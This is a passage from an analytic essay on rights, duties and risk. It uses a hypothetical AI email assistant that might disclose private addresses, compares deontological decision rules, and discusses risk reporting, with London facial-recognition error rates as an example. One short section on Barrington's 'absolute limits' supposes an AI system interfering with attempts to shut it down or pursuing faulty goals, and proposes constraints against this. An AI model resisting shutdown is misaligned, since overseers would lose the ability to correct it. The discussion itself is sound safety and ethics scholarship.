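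The company could reply that each disclosure has a cause, such as an ambiguously worded email. But the bullet's position also has a cause, namely how the cylinder spun. Smith asks whether the harm needs an explanation beyond the action. An assistant that reads email deals with ambiguous wording every day, so a disclosure caused by such wording doesn't need one.

Now suppose the company adds separate software that blocks every address unless the user has approved sending that address to that person. If the assistant still reveals an address without approval, the engineer has to find out how the block failed. This case resembles the toaster, so the normic risk is low and the company infringes nobody's right by exposing them to that risk.

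Where the line falls depends partly on how an assessor describes the action. A disclosure needs much less explaining when a company launches software with a block it knows to be faulty than when it launches software with a working block. Smith accepts that his account would need a more principled way of choosing descriptions.

### Objections to the normalcy test

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson criticise a related theory of Smith's, which allows people to ignore sufficiently abnormal possibilities when making decisions. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections.

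One objection is that the theory lets people ignore very severe harms. Radon, a radioactive gas, usually escapes from building materials only in tiny amounts. Lundgren and Stefánsson say a dangerous amount would be very abnormal, but builders still shouldn't ignore the possibility. Smith replies that normalcy depends on the evidence. A dangerous batch would need explaining if someone had thoroughly tested that batch and cleared it, but not if the only evidence was a low average.

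A company that relies on Smith's test can't show that it respects people's rights just by reporting a very low failure rate. If testers ran ten million simulated errands and found ten disclosures, they would know the average rate, but by Smith's reasoning a low average doesn't make the next disclosure abnormal. Evidence that the block works in the version people will use is closer to a test of the batch.

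Another objection is that people could ignore risks that are easy to reduce, such as the early stages of an illness with an effective treatment. Smith replies that a traveller who has no symptoms of Lyme disease and hasn't noticed a tick bite may book a trip without considering the disease. That seems reasonable for someone deciding about his own holiday, but less so for a company deciding how to protect other people's addresses.

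The remaining objection is that when two options are equally good in every normal situation, someone who ignores abnormal situations has no reason to avoid the one that is worse in an abnormal situation. Smith suggests breaking the tie by expected utility, which takes every possibility into account. The company would then have to add a second block if it cost nothing and mattered only when the first one failed. But if the second block cost even one euro, there would be no tie, and the theory would permit the company to leave it out. Smith also permits people to decide by expected utility from the start, but doesn't require it.

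The right against normic risk has a similar weakness. Smith imagines a river behind a high fence, with penalties for trespassing. Anyone who came to harm would have had to get past the fence, so the normic risk is low, even if so many people live nearby that someone will probably get past it and be harmed. Similarly, an assistant with a block might reveal 1,000 addresses a year through rare faults, while one without a block might reveal 100 through ordinary misjudgements. On this view, only the second would infringe people's rights by exposing them to risk. Smith says anyone who finds such results unacceptable should look for an explanation beyond the right against risk.

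The paralysis problem could also return. If a harmful message is a normal outcome of a language model, then any company that lets such a model send messages infringes the rights of everyone it might harm, even if the chance of harm is one in a trillion.

### The 100 million people

The answers give very different verdicts on the people whom the company exposes, including those whose information stays private.

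| Answer | Whose rights does the exposure infringe? | May the company launch the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute right against any risk | All 100 million | No |
| Right against yearly risks above one in 500,000 | Nobody's | Yes, as far as this right is concerned |
| McCarthy | All 100 million | Yes, if the benefits sufficiently outweigh the burdens |
| Steigleder | Those of anyone exposed without a sufficient reason | Probably not without a stronger reason for exposing non-users |
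| Smith, without the block | All 100 million | Not merely because users find it convenient |
| Smith, with the block | Nobody's | Yes, as far as this right is concerned |

Smith's two rows can differ even if the assistant reveals the same number of addresses. If the company added the block but rare faults still caused 100 disclosures a year, the company would stop infringing 100 million people's right against risk, but the expected harm would still be 100,000 units.

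## What should a duty forbid when a violation is only possible?

Suppose people have no right against risk, only a right against the disclosure itself. The company still has a duty not to reveal anyone's private information, and it has to decide whether to launch the assistant before it can know whether it will break that duty. An assessor who adds up expected harms would count a one-in-a-million chance of a disclosure as a millionth as bad as a disclosure. The duty, however, is a constraint. It forbids revealing someone's address even when that would do more good overall, but it includes no rule for scaling by probability, so it remains unclear what it forbids when a disclosure is only possible.

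The difficulty is greatest for absolutists, who hold that no amount of good can justify breaking certain duties. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) repeats Michael Huemer's examples of absolutists: Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing someone for a crime they didn't commit, and Nozick on coercion. Critics have since extended the objection to less strict views, including moderate deontology and theories of rights.

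### Certain, possible and probable violations

If an absolutist said that the duty forbids only acts that are certain to break it, the duty would hardly ever apply, because almost no act is certain to break it. Even a company that left everyone's messages on an unprotected server couldn't be certain that anyone would read them.

If the duty forbids every act that might break it, the paralysis problem returns. Even sending an email would be forbidden, because it might go to the wrong person.

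An infinite penalty for each disclosure has the same result. No finite benefit can outweigh the penalty, but even a one-in-a-million chance of incurring it is an infinite expected harm, so the assessor can't tell a careful assistant from one that publishes everybody's address. Tarsney adds in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that the problem gets worse if keeping a duty has infinite positive value, because almost every act has some chance of keeping a duty and some chance of breaking one, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

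Under lexical priority, the company compares its options by expected violations, and considers benefits only if there is a tie. This avoids infinite numbers and distinguishes small risks from large ones, but it makes the smallest difference in risk decisive. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who says that people who follow such a rule "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Similarly, if a useless version of the assistant were very slightly safer than a useful one, the company would have to choose the useless one.

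Many absolutists therefore adopt the threshold view, on which a duty forbids an act only if the probability that the act violates it exceeds some level. Benefits can justify the risk only below that level. Tarsney points out that this looks odd close to the threshold. If the threshold were between 27 and 28 per cent, there would be nothing wrong with a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise, but a 28 per cent chance would be strictly forbidden.

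### Two skiers and two errands

Smith and Jackson (2006) also raised a logical problem for the threshold view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. (This is Michael Smith, not the Smith who proposed the normalcy test.) In Tarsney's retelling of their case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You think you ought to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but must never kill an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident. You can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

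Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You ought to shoot the skier on the left, since the risk of killing an innocent person is below the threshold, and you ought to shoot the skier on the right for the same reason. But if you shoot both, the chance that at least one is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

or 7.84 per cent. That is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both. Nobody can follow all three instructions.

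Moving the threshold doesn't help. Wherever it is, two independent acts can each have a probability p of breaking the duty that is just below the threshold, while the probability that at least one of them breaks it, 2p − p², is above the threshold.

The assistant can produce the same contradiction. Suppose two unusual errands each carry a 4 per cent chance of revealing a different non-user's address. The company may let the assistant run either errand but not both. If the company judges errands one at a time, it will keep approving such errands, and after seventeen the assistant is more likely than not to have revealed someone's address.

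Smith and Jackson also imagine that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 7.84 per cent risk, so the threshold view forbids it, while apparently allowing you to kill the same two people with two bullets.

### One person at a time

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that constraints protect people individually. Tenenbaum (2017) explains their reasoning in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. Each skier, left and right, has a claim that you not kill him if he is innocent, but there is no combined person, "left-or-right", who has such a claim. You therefore compare the threshold with the 4 per cent risk to each skier, not with the combined 7.84 per cent.

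Criminal punishment gives this reply some support. A country that runs courts for long enough will almost certainly punish some innocent people, yet few deontologists think it is wrong to have courts. It would be different if the country punished a woman it knew was almost certainly innocent in order to reduce the total number of wrongful convictions.

Tenenbaum notes, crediting Huemer with the objection, that the reply doesn't help when the risks fall on the same person. If both errands put the same woman's address at risk, her chance of a disclosure is 7.84 per cent and the contradiction returns. The company could add up the risks to her from all its errands, but it would then have to choose a period over which to add them, as with a right against high risks.

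Tenenbaum's main counterexample has the opposite structure, with a tiny risk to each of a great many people. A man wants to drive to a shop to buy running shoes, but driving will release a virus from his car. At any moment exactly one person on earth isn't immune, and the virus spreads so fast that it will almost certainly kill whoever that is within the hour. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far below any threshold, but surely the man may not drive to the shop.

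Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can answer that consequences still count below the threshold, and a near-certain death outweighs a pair of shoes. Tenenbaum therefore mentions a harder version, in which a trolley is about to kill one person and diverting it would release the virus. One person dies either way, so consequences don't decide the matter, and no individual faces a risk above the threshold. Tenenbaum thinks it would still be wrong to divert the trolley. Not everyone will share this reaction, but an argument supports it. If imposing a risk is wrong, it must be because of the wrong done if the harm happens. If the virus kills someone, that particular person will have an ordinary complaint, and the driver knew in advance that somebody would.

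### What a consistent rule needs

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks whether any rule could do better, and sets out what critics of absolutism seem to expect of one. The rule must give a verdict on every act, and it must meet four further conditions:

- It permits some acts that might break a duty.
- It forbids some acts that aren't certain to break one.
- It gives morally equivalent acts the same verdict, however anyone describes them.
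- When someone must choose between two equally good acts, it permits only the less wrongful one.

Lee-Stronach proves that no rule can meet the first three conditions if it judges each act only by that act's own risk, whether it measures risk by probability, expected harm or something else. Such a rule has to set some forbidden level of risk, and the risks of several permitted acts can add up to that level. It also fails the last condition. If the company's only two options carry a 10 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of the same disclosure, a 5 per cent threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

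Rules that compare an act with its alternatives, such as lexical priority, can meet all the conditions. Lexical priority allows a risk when every alternative is at least as risky. That satisfies the first condition, but the rule could still forbid sending an email if some alternative were less risky. According to Lee-Stronach's thesis, Huemer raises the problem of risk for every theory that ranks one consideration above any amount of another. Such theories can either let the slightest risk override everything else or adopt a threshold and face the problem in the skiers case.

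Lee-Stronach's other solution is to cap benefits. Suppose a disclosure still has a severity of 1,000 units, but the benefits of everything the company does can never add up to more than 50. A 4 per cent risk has an expected harm of 40 units, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 6 per cent risk has an expected harm of 60 units, so no benefit can. The two errands together have an expected harm of 80 units, which is also too much. This time there is no contradiction, because once one errand has brought the benefits close to the cap, the other adds almost nothing, so the company should run one errand and stop.

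Capping the value of saving lives has the drawback that a benefit to one person counts for less when many others have already benefited. Barrington's thesis illustrates this with Gary, the president of a charity, who will save five million lives by going to work. He can drive an ordinary car, or spend a dollar more to drive one that removes carbon from the air and saves one extra life. Under the cap, the five million lives bring the total value so close to the limit that the extra life can be worth less than the dollar.

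Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. If someone tortures a child to make a city happy, the city's happiness counts little or not at all in favour of what they did. That is plausible when the wrong is certain, but it is less clear why a small risk of wrongdoing should make the millionth person helped count for less than the first.

### A threshold of 50 per cent

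Tarsney keeps the threshold and tries to show that it isn't arbitrary. The argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay $2, so nobody has a reason to choose the heads ticket.

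Suppose you have a ticket to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 units to you and painting is worth 5. As an absolutist, you rank keeping a promise above any ordinary benefit and breaking one below any ordinary loss. If p is the probability that you promised, each option has the following possible outcomes and probabilities.

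| | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 20 | Keeps a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | p | p |
| Go to the game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

If p is at least 1 − p, or 50 per cent, painting does at least as well as going to the game in every column, so you have to paint. Below 50 per cent, neither option dominates, and this argument doesn't rule out going to the game. The 50 per cent threshold follows from the structure of the choice, so nobody has to choose it.

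But a 50 per cent threshold is very high for serious duties. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't ignore a 49 per cent chance that a defendant is innocent, and offers the threshold as a minimum to which absolutists can add stricter principles. The threshold also depends on treating the fulfilment of a duty as supremely valuable. That makes some sense for keeping a promise, but not disclosing someone's address hardly seems supremely valuable. If it isn't, not launching dominates launching only if a disclosure is certain, and the threshold disappears. Tarsney shows in related work that a person who is also very uncertain about the other values at stake can face a much lower threshold, even one close to zero.

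To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes that people judge each choice separately and not ask for the combined risk of several choices. You may then shoot both skiers. You may also do it with one bullet, because you are still making two choices, one about each skier. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, and a 5 per cent threshold forbids it. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could have killed them separately. Tarsney finds this extremely counterintuitive but thinks every alternative is at least as bad, and argues for this with a chain of cases:

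1. A woman may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do the same, in different places, with different potential victims.
3. One woman may do it a thousand times over her life.
4. She may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She may press one master button that does the work of all thousand.
6. She may press it even if the separate buttons don't exist.
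7. She may press it even if she knows that exactly ten of the thousand people are innocent.
8. She may press it even if she knows the ten people's names.

By the last step she is knowingly killing ten named people to save ten thousand, which absolutism forbids. An absolutist therefore has to reject one of the steps, though each looks harmless. Tarsney would reject the sixth, which combines a thousand choices into one. For a company, rejecting that step would make the permissibility of a risk depend on whether the company could have launched its product separately for each person.

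### Giving duties a finite weight

Seth Lazar's deontological decision theory has no threshold to exploit. Lazar keeps ordinary decision theory's principles that people can compare the strength of their reasons and should discount each reason in proportion to its probability, so a 4 per cent chance of breaking a duty counts 4 per cent as much as breaking it. He accounts for constraints with reasons that apply to a particular agent, such as the company's special reason not to reveal an address itself.

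Lazar departs from ordinary decision theory's rule for choosing between acts because of cases like these. You may divert a trolley to save ten people, even though it will then kill two. If you can save either ten strangers or your son, you may save your son. But you may not divert a trolley towards two people to save your son. If reasons had only one kind of strength, saving ten people would matter more than not killing two, and saving your son would matter at least as much as saving ten, so you could divert the trolley to save him. Lazar therefore separates a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one.

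Under one rule he proposes, an act is permissible if no alternative is better in expectation, or if every better alternative would either burden the agent unreasonably or be better only because it benefits the agent. How much of a burden a company could claim is an open question. Lost revenue is a burden, but few people would accept it as a reason to keep exposing strangers to risk.

Tarsney objects that finite weights give up most of what is distinctive about deontology. Large enough benefits would still outweigh any finite penalty and permit the assistant to risk a violation. Lazar also admits that the theory has trouble accommodating the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a life, and that a series of choices can get a different verdict from the same choices taken one by one. He thinks the work is worth doing partly because engineers build AI on decision theory, and without a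 deontological version "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists".

### Different acts instead of different odds

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply a duty by a probability at all. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, as an investor does with money. Deontologists don't aim to maximise the number of duties kept, so it is unclear what 4 per cent of a broken duty would measure.

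On Tenenbaum's view, duties apply to types of intentional action, and a change in risk can change the type of action someone is performing. Killing a person, endangering a person and exposing a person to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. You may endanger someone only for a very significant good, but you may impose a trivial risk for a small one. Probability alone doesn't determine the type of act. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fired at from ten metres away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering someone.

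Whether a duty forbids an act depends more on what you know than on the probability of a violation. If your dinner guest may be vegetarian, you should ask her rather than calculate the chance and cook accordingly. Once she has told you, you can stop asking, because you know. How much evidence you need to know something may depend on what is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines charging children to pet a llama that doesn't spit. If being spat on would merely upset a girl, you know enough to let her pet the llama, but if it would leave her in agony for life, it no longer seems right to say that you know the llama won't spit.

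This partly suits the assistant's maker, which would have to find out whether its safeguards work before relying on a low estimate. But the company can't find out whose addresses the assistant will reveal. Tenenbaum's categories also have no exact boundaries, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance endangers someone's privacy, and no calculation would settle it.

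Tenenbaum's view doesn't avoid the problem of repeated acts either. A man takes his dog to work, where one colleague has a serious allergy that would be triggered only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog. The risk is minimal, so he may bring the dog. Then he gets a new job operating the lift. Each trip is as safe as before, but the total risk over the years is significant. Tenenbaum accepts that each trip can be permissible while the whole series is not. He sees this as an advantage of the view, because adopting a policy is a different act from making one trip.

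### Rounding the expected violations

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a numerical rule. The company gives each possible violation a weight, calculates the expected weight for each option, and rounds the result. It then picks the option with the best rounded figure, using ordinary expected value to break ties.

Suppose a disclosure has a duty weight of −100 and the company rounds expected weights to the nearest 10. An errand with a 4 per cent chance of a disclosure has an expected weight of −4, which rounds to zero. Running the errand then ties with not running it, so its benefits can decide. Two such errands considered together have an expected weight of −8, which rounds to −10, so no benefit can justify running both.

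Barrington rounds the expected weight because rounding the probability has strange results. He compares two military commanders who want to test a missile and ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3 per cent. Boris's missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a building with 99 and a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting one with 101. Boris must not fire, but Doris may, because each of her possible accidents falls below the cut-off. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases, so Barrington's rule treats them alike. Unlike a threshold on probability, his rule also distinguishes a 4 per cent chance of revealing one address from a 4 per cent chance of revealing a thousand.

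Rounding doesn't stop people from dividing up risks. Someone could replace a certain killing with a hundred acts that each have a 1 per cent chance of killing, and each would round to zero. Barrington suggests allowing less risk to anyone who has already taken some. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the other has used up a "moral risk budget". Tarsney may be right about individuals, but such a budget is less odd for companies. For example, a regulator that limits a factory's total yearly emissions may refuse it a new chimney because of the emissions from its existing ones.

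### Absolute limits for AI systems

Barrington proposes building such limits into AI systems, mainly as a safeguard against faulty goals. If a system concludes that killing millions of people would be best, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that people would want it to do so, so a firm prohibition should improve its behaviour. A limit could also stop a system from trying disastrous acts while it learns, or from interfering with attempts to shut it down. Barrington also suggests a limit that would protect rights directly, by forbidding decisions whose expected value depends on someone's race, class or gender.

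One way to train such a system is to punish it for taking a risk even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training would reward a system for the cures and punish it heavily for the deaths. Barrington would punish it every time it prescribed the drug. Alternatively, the system could have two components, one that looks for the most valuable act and one that vetoes any act too likely to violate a duty.

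The argument is theoretical, and Barrington acknowledges that someone has to specify the limits well. A system forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. The veto also wouldn't prevent the assistant's yearly disclosures, because the risk to a user from a single errand, about one in 500 million, rounds to zero, so the veto would allow ordinary errands.

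### Ronnie's revolver

The rule has a stranger consequence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is Chamber 1 and Ronnie doesn't pull the trigger, many people will die. Barrington doesn't say how many, so suppose it is 1,000.

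| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull it | 1,000 other people die | Nothing happens |

If killing has a weight of −100, a 1% chance of killing gives pulling the trigger an expected weight of −1, which rounds to zero. The options then tie on weight, so the choice depends on expected value. Ronnie should pull the trigger, because that reduces expected deaths from ten to 0.01.

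But suppose he knew which chamber was loaded. If it were Chamber 1, pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber, which his duty forbids whatever the benefit. If another chamber were loaded, he would frighten her for nothing. So he shouldn't pull the trigger in either case, yet he should pull it when he doesn't know which case he is in.

This breaks the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. If you should do something given that a fact is true, and also given that it is false, then you should do it. Anyone who maximises expected value obeys this principle, so Barrington's rule can't be restated as expected-value maximisation.

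It can be right to do something you know you wouldn't do with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor who can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first will probably relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. With full information, her choice would depend on which drug was the cure, but Ronnie would do the same thing whatever he learned, which makes his case harder to defend.

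### Irrational or only different?

Barrington replies that Ronnie's uncertainty explains his choice. If he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid the choice, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have nothing to gain. While he is uncertain, the risk is low enough for his duty to permit the choice, and the possible benefit is large enough to matter. Decision theorists often argue that people who break such principles will make choices certain to leave them worse off. Barrington answers that absolutists don't judge their choices only by results, so an outcome with less value isn't necessarily a failure by their own standards.

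This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but the rule can also give a company a reason not to find out whether it would violate someone's rights. Suppose a security update would stop thieves from stealing 1,000 people's messages, but has a 1 per cent chance of making the assistant reveal one woman's address. A free test would show whether the update would reveal it. Without the test, the risk rounds to zero and the company installs the update. With the test, there is a 1 per cent chance that the company learns the update would reveal her address, in which case it must not install the update and the thieves get the messages. Skipping the test leads to 0.01 expected disclosures, while running it leads to ten expected thefts. If the company has no equally strict duty to prevent thefts, then under Barrington's rule it should not run the test.

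A company that maximised expected value would never have a reason to avoid a free test, because it could always ignore the result. A separate duty to investigate would make a company following the rule run the test, but the company would then accept the ten expected thefts. The rule is coherent in that it always determines what to do, but it is worrying when the company or AI system following it chooses how closely to examine its own risks.

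Barrington's thesis describes a similar loophole, which Barrington finds difficult to justify. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, Ronnie may not pull the trigger. But he could toss five coins and pull it only if they all land heads. Before the toss, the chance of killing Amber is about 3 per cent, which is low enough that benefits could justify it. If all five land heads, though, the risk returns to 99 per cent and the rule forbids him to shoot, so he could carry out the plan only by handing it over to a machine.

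### What each rule gives up

People who want to protect rights under risk usually want five things, and the main rules differ in which of these they provide. The table's entries hold if an assessor applies the finite penalty, lexical priority and the cap to all of a company's acts together.

| Rule | Allows small risks for good reasons | Lets no benefit justify a near-certain violation | Gives the same verdict however acts are divided | Obeys the sure-thing principle | Counts every beneficiary equally |
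|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical priority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capped benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold for each act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rounding | Yes | Yes | Only if it tracks earlier risks | No | Yes |

None of them provides all five, and one of Lee-Stronach's proofs helps explain why. If every benefit counts for the same amount whatever else happens, and the company maximises expected value, enough benefits will outweigh any violation. To keep the constraint, the company has to stop counting benefits this way or stop maximising expected value.

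So a duty can protect rights consistently without letting large benefits justify violations, but each way of doing this has a drawback. Lexical priority is too restrictive because it would stop nearly everything useful. The choice between a cap and rounding is closer. A cap fits easily into existing risk assessments, but the people who would benefit last could fairly ask why they count for so little. Rounding treats them equally, but a regulator would have to require tests that the company has a reason to avoid.

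Someone must decide which acts' risks to add together, and this choice matters more than the exact threshold. If each person the assistant affects faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk of disclosure, and the company adds up the risks for all of them, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year passes 5 per cent at about 51,000 people.

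## Is a one-in-a-million risk small when a hundred million people bear it?

The assistant affects 100 million people, about two thousand times as many as it takes to pass 5 per cent. If disclosures are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a year without any is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ e^−100

where e is about 2.718. That is a decimal point followed by 43 zeros and a 4. The chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − e^−100, so the company can treat it as certain. A one-in-a-million risk and a practical certainty are both correct descriptions of the same product in the same year.

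### What is the probability of what?

The chance that an AI system harms a particular person is different from the chance that it harms anyone at all. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall's *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* compares this to a weather forecast. A 40 per cent chance of rain may mean that it has rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days, or that the chance is 40 per cent at any given moment, in which case some rain by evening is almost certain. Similarly, an assessor of an AI system can ask how likely one interaction is to cause harm, or how likely at least one interaction is to cause harm this year.

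For the assistant, with 500 errands per user per year, the possible answers are far apart.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One errand reveals something private about the user who asked for it | 1 in 500 million |
| A particular person suffers a disclosure this year | 1 in a million |
| A particular person suffers a disclosure within fifty years | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Somebody suffers a disclosure today | About 1 in 4 |
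| Somebody suffers a disclosure this year | Practically certain |

The last row can be as misleading as the first. Suppose a small company has 1,000 customers, each with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disclosure. The chance that it exposes anyone this year is about 10 per cent. By that measure it looks much safer than the assistant, although each of its customers is a hundred times as likely to be exposed. Any email provider with enough customers will also eventually send something private to the wrong person.

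A complete calculation of expected harm gives the same result whichever event the assessor chooses. The assistant's users run 40 billion errands a year, and one errand in 400 million reveals something about somebody, user or not, which again gives 100 disclosures. The choice matters when an assessor compares a probability with a cut-off, or scores it on a likelihood scale, without multiplying by the number of occasions. If the cut-off were one in 100,000, the assistant would pass on the probability per errand or per person per year, but fail on the probability of any disclosure during the year.

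It also matters who bears the repeated risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall mention social media posts, each of which might slightly affect a user's mental health. Those effects add up in one person, who has an obvious reason to care about the total. The assistant's 100 disclosures mostly happen to 100 different people, so no one person suffers all the harm.

### False alerts in London

Police use of live facial recognition provides some measured error rates. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts, and alert officers to possible matches. A false alert wrongly matches a passer-by with someone on the list.

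The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 live facial recognition deployments in London between 6 January and 16 October 2026. Its rows add up to an estimated 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them confirmed false.

| Event | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A face passing the cameras sets off a false alert | 17 in 4.65 million | 1 in 273,000 |
| An alert is false | 17 in 2,880 | 1 in 170 |
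| A deployment has at least one false alert | 16 in 295 | 1 in 18 |

The rate per face was similar a year earlier. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or about one in 300,000.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that dividing by the number of faces makes the technology look more accurate than it is. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. That is about one false alert per 1,200 faces, but 87.5 per cent of all alerts. The Met now does well on both measures. The news site SE Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

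Error rates per face and per alert can still be very far apart. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a trial by the British Transport Police, which had scanned over 330,000 faces by June with one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate per face was slightly lower than the Met's, but the error rate per alert was 100%. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the trial had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match, and had led directly to no arrests.

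A commuter who wants to know how likely the cameras are to wrongly flag her needs the rate of false alerts per face scanned, but an officer deciding how to treat the person in front of him after an alert needs the rate per alert.

The Met's face counts are estimates, and someone who walks past twice presumably counts twice. Its table also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, some of which may have been false. The table gives the false alert rate for a deployment in Uxbridge as 0.00008 per cent, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008 per cent, a hundred times higher. Anyone relying on such rates needs the numbers of false alerts and faces to check them.

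A scan might also infringe a right, even without a false alert. If every scan interferes with privacy, the cameras interfered with it about 4.65 million times.

False alerts differ in severity too. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers didn't stop four of the ten people in its 2025 figures, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them. In February 2024, the cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a youth worker. SE Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints, and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents.

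Thompson challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case*, point out that the judges considered only the issues he had raised about the policy's legality. The ruling therefore does not establish that one false alert in 273,000 faces is an acceptable rate.

### Who gets the false alerts?

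Eight of the ten people in the 2025 figures were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases are few, but they still provide some evidence. Suppose the cameras were equally likely to misidentify anyone who walked past. If 30 per cent of those people were black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people in about one in 600 such years. If half were black, it would happen in about one in 18. So whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras, and without that information nobody can dismiss it or blame the software for it.

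The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says that the National Physical Laboratory tested the system and found it balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings the force uses. Results on the street could still be uneven, because they also depend on where officers put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. If a large share of the people on the list are black, a black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. The 2026 table doesn't give the ethnicity of the people falsely identified, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

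An average rate can hide differences like this. If a fifth of the three million faces belonged to black people, their rate was one false alert in 75,000 faces, and everyone else's was one in 1.2 million. The assistant could have the same problem. Suppose all its disclosures affected people within a group of one million whose names the model tends to confuse. Each member of the group would face a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and the other 99 million people would face none, but the expected harm would still be 100,000 units. The group might also have a separate complaint of discrimination, which the sum would leave out.

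### Choosing a convenient probability

Companies can also do what Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call risk hacking by choosing which event to report the risk for. The assistant's maker could, for example, report a risk of one in 500 million without mentioning that this is the risk per errand.

It can also choose how to deal with missing evidence. In the pilot described earlier, which had no disclosures among 100,000 people, past frequency alone gave a risk of zero. A Bayesian would use the data to adjust a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing them. A cautious assessor may use an upper bound, the highest risk that is still plausible given the data. These methods are all respectable, but they give very different forecasts for a launch to 100 million people.

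| Method | Estimated yearly risk per person | Disclosures per year | Expected harm (units) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Bayesian, with a prior worth one disclosure among a million earlier users | 0.9 in a million | 91 | 91,000 | Passes |
| Bayesian, with a prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely | 10 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Fails |
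| 95 per cent upper bound | 30 in a million | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | Fails |

Switching from frequencies to Bayesian methods therefore doesn't prevent risk hacking, since a company that chooses its own prior can largely choose its result. An upper bound is harder to abuse. When nothing has gone wrong among n people, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is roughly 3/n, so a company with less data gets a higher estimate and has a reason to collect more. The assistant breaks even at a risk of eight in a million, so its maker would need a year without disclosures among about 375,000 people to show that the risk is no higher than that.

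The drawback is that small companies may never have enough data. A firm with 10,000 customers and a year without incidents could claim only that its risk was below about 300 in a million, even if its product was much safer than the assistant. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall note that measurement costs are hardest on small and medium-sized companies, and that some of the most serious events are so rare that nobody can measure their probability.

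### One failure that exposes everybody

Some failures would not show up even in a very large pilot. Suppose a different version of the assistant never misjudges an errand but keeps everyone's messages in one database. Each year, the database has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking all 100 million people's messages at once.

| | Scattered failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
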